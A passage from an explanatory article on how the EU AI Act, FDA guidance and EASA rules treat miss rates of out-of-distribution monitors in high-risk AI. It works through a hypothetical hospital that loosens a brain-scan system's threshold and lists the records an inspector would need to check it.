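European aviation has its own regulation. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes detailed rules for civil aviation. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to design systems that monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain and notify users when they do not. This objective does not specify a miss rate.

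The main texts are specific about procedures and leave the error rate to the developer.

| Text | What it specifies | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Application dates and a minimum period for keeping logs | Acceptable risk, accuracy level and metric, miss rate |
| FDA guidance | Three parts of a change control plan | Acceptance criteria, subject to FDA review |
| EASA concept paper | Monitoring of inputs and notification of users | Miss rate of the monitor |
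| Hodge and colleagues | Form of a measurable requirement | Both error rates |

### A hospital loosens its threshold

Suppose the provider of the brain-scan system has declared a miss rate of 5% and set the threshold at 2.355, where the better detector flags 281 scans a day. Half the reviewers fall ill, and the rest can handle only 150 scans a day, so the hospital raises the threshold to 3.38 to reduce the flags to that number. The system now misses about 54 OOD scans a day instead of 10, which raises the miss rate to 27%. By the earlier estimates, this means one harm about every four days instead of one every 20.

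The model is unchanged, but whether the hospital has changed the approved device depends on what the provider documented. If the instructions allow thresholds up to 3.5 and give the miss rate for each, the hospital has used the system as approved and has itself decided how much error to accept for its patients. If the instructions fix the threshold at 2.355, the hospital has made a change the provider did not plan for, and the declared miss rate no longer applies. This looks like a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, in which case Article 25 would treat the hospital as the provider, with all of a provider's duties, including the new conformity assessment.

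In the US, a manufacturer that made this change would probably need a new authorisation, because missing five times as many OOD scans could significantly affect safety. A change control plan would remove that need only if it allowed the higher miss rate. The FDA addresses its guidance to manufacturers, so it is less clear what a hospital must do if it changes the setting itself.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the hospital must monitor the system and inform the provider of relevant problems. If it has reason to believe the system poses a risk to health, it must also inform the market surveillance authority and suspend use. A hospital that knew its miss rate had risen to 27% would find it hard to argue that it had nothing to report. The Act also requires that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but this duty applies to the uses in Annex III, so it would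 not normally cover patients whose scans are analysed by a medical device.

In the US, notification depends more on the individual plan. The FDA may require a plan to include notification if the device does not work as intended. Manufacturers must keep their own records of changes too small to need a new submission. For devices in the strictest approval route, they must also send the FDA periodic reports.

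The hospital could cause the same harm without changing the threshold. It could let the system act on any flagged scan that has waited two hours, or give reviewers only ten seconds for each scan. The recorded threshold would still be 2.355, so an inspector who checked only whether the device had changed would find nothing wrong, though the hospital might be breaching its duty to provide human oversight. A safety case that includes the reviewers would reveal the problem, because the reviewers could no longer meet the requirement that applies to them.

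The hospital should instead keep 2.355 as the action threshold and raise only the labelling threshold, so that the 131 flagged scans that nobody can review get the fallback. The provider can include this rule in its first assessment or its change control plan, and state the backlog at which the hospital must stop using the system. Staff would then know in advance what they may change without asking anyone.

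### Records that let an outsider check a threshold

An inspector, or an expert acting for an injured patient, would need these records from the provider and the hospital:

| Record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The tolerance, its unit, the reasons for it and who approved it | Whether the threshold follows from a decision that someone made |
| The rule for labelling an input as OOD | Whether developer and reviewers counted the same inputs as misses |
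| Every threshold and model version, with dates, reasons and the person responsible | Which settings applied to a particular scan |
| Scores and labels of the calibration set, how the team selected it, and all thresholds tried | Whether the calculation and its margin are right |
| Score, decision and time for every input, including accepted ones | How many inputs a different threshold would have flagged |
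| Random audit results, with selection probabilities | The miss rate in use |
| Number of reviewers, waiting times and reviewer error rates | Whether flagged inputs received a proper review |
| Notices to the provider and authorities | Who knew about a change, and when |

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the hospital with the better detector, because its random audits would find only three or four misses in that time, too few for an inspector to reliably distinguish a miss rate of 5% from one of 10%. The hospital should therefore keep its audit results for as long as it uses the system.

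The European Union has dropped its plan for a compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after release. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. If the template had fields for the threshold, the measured miss rate and the number of audited cases used to calculate it, inspectors could compare hospitals that use the same system.
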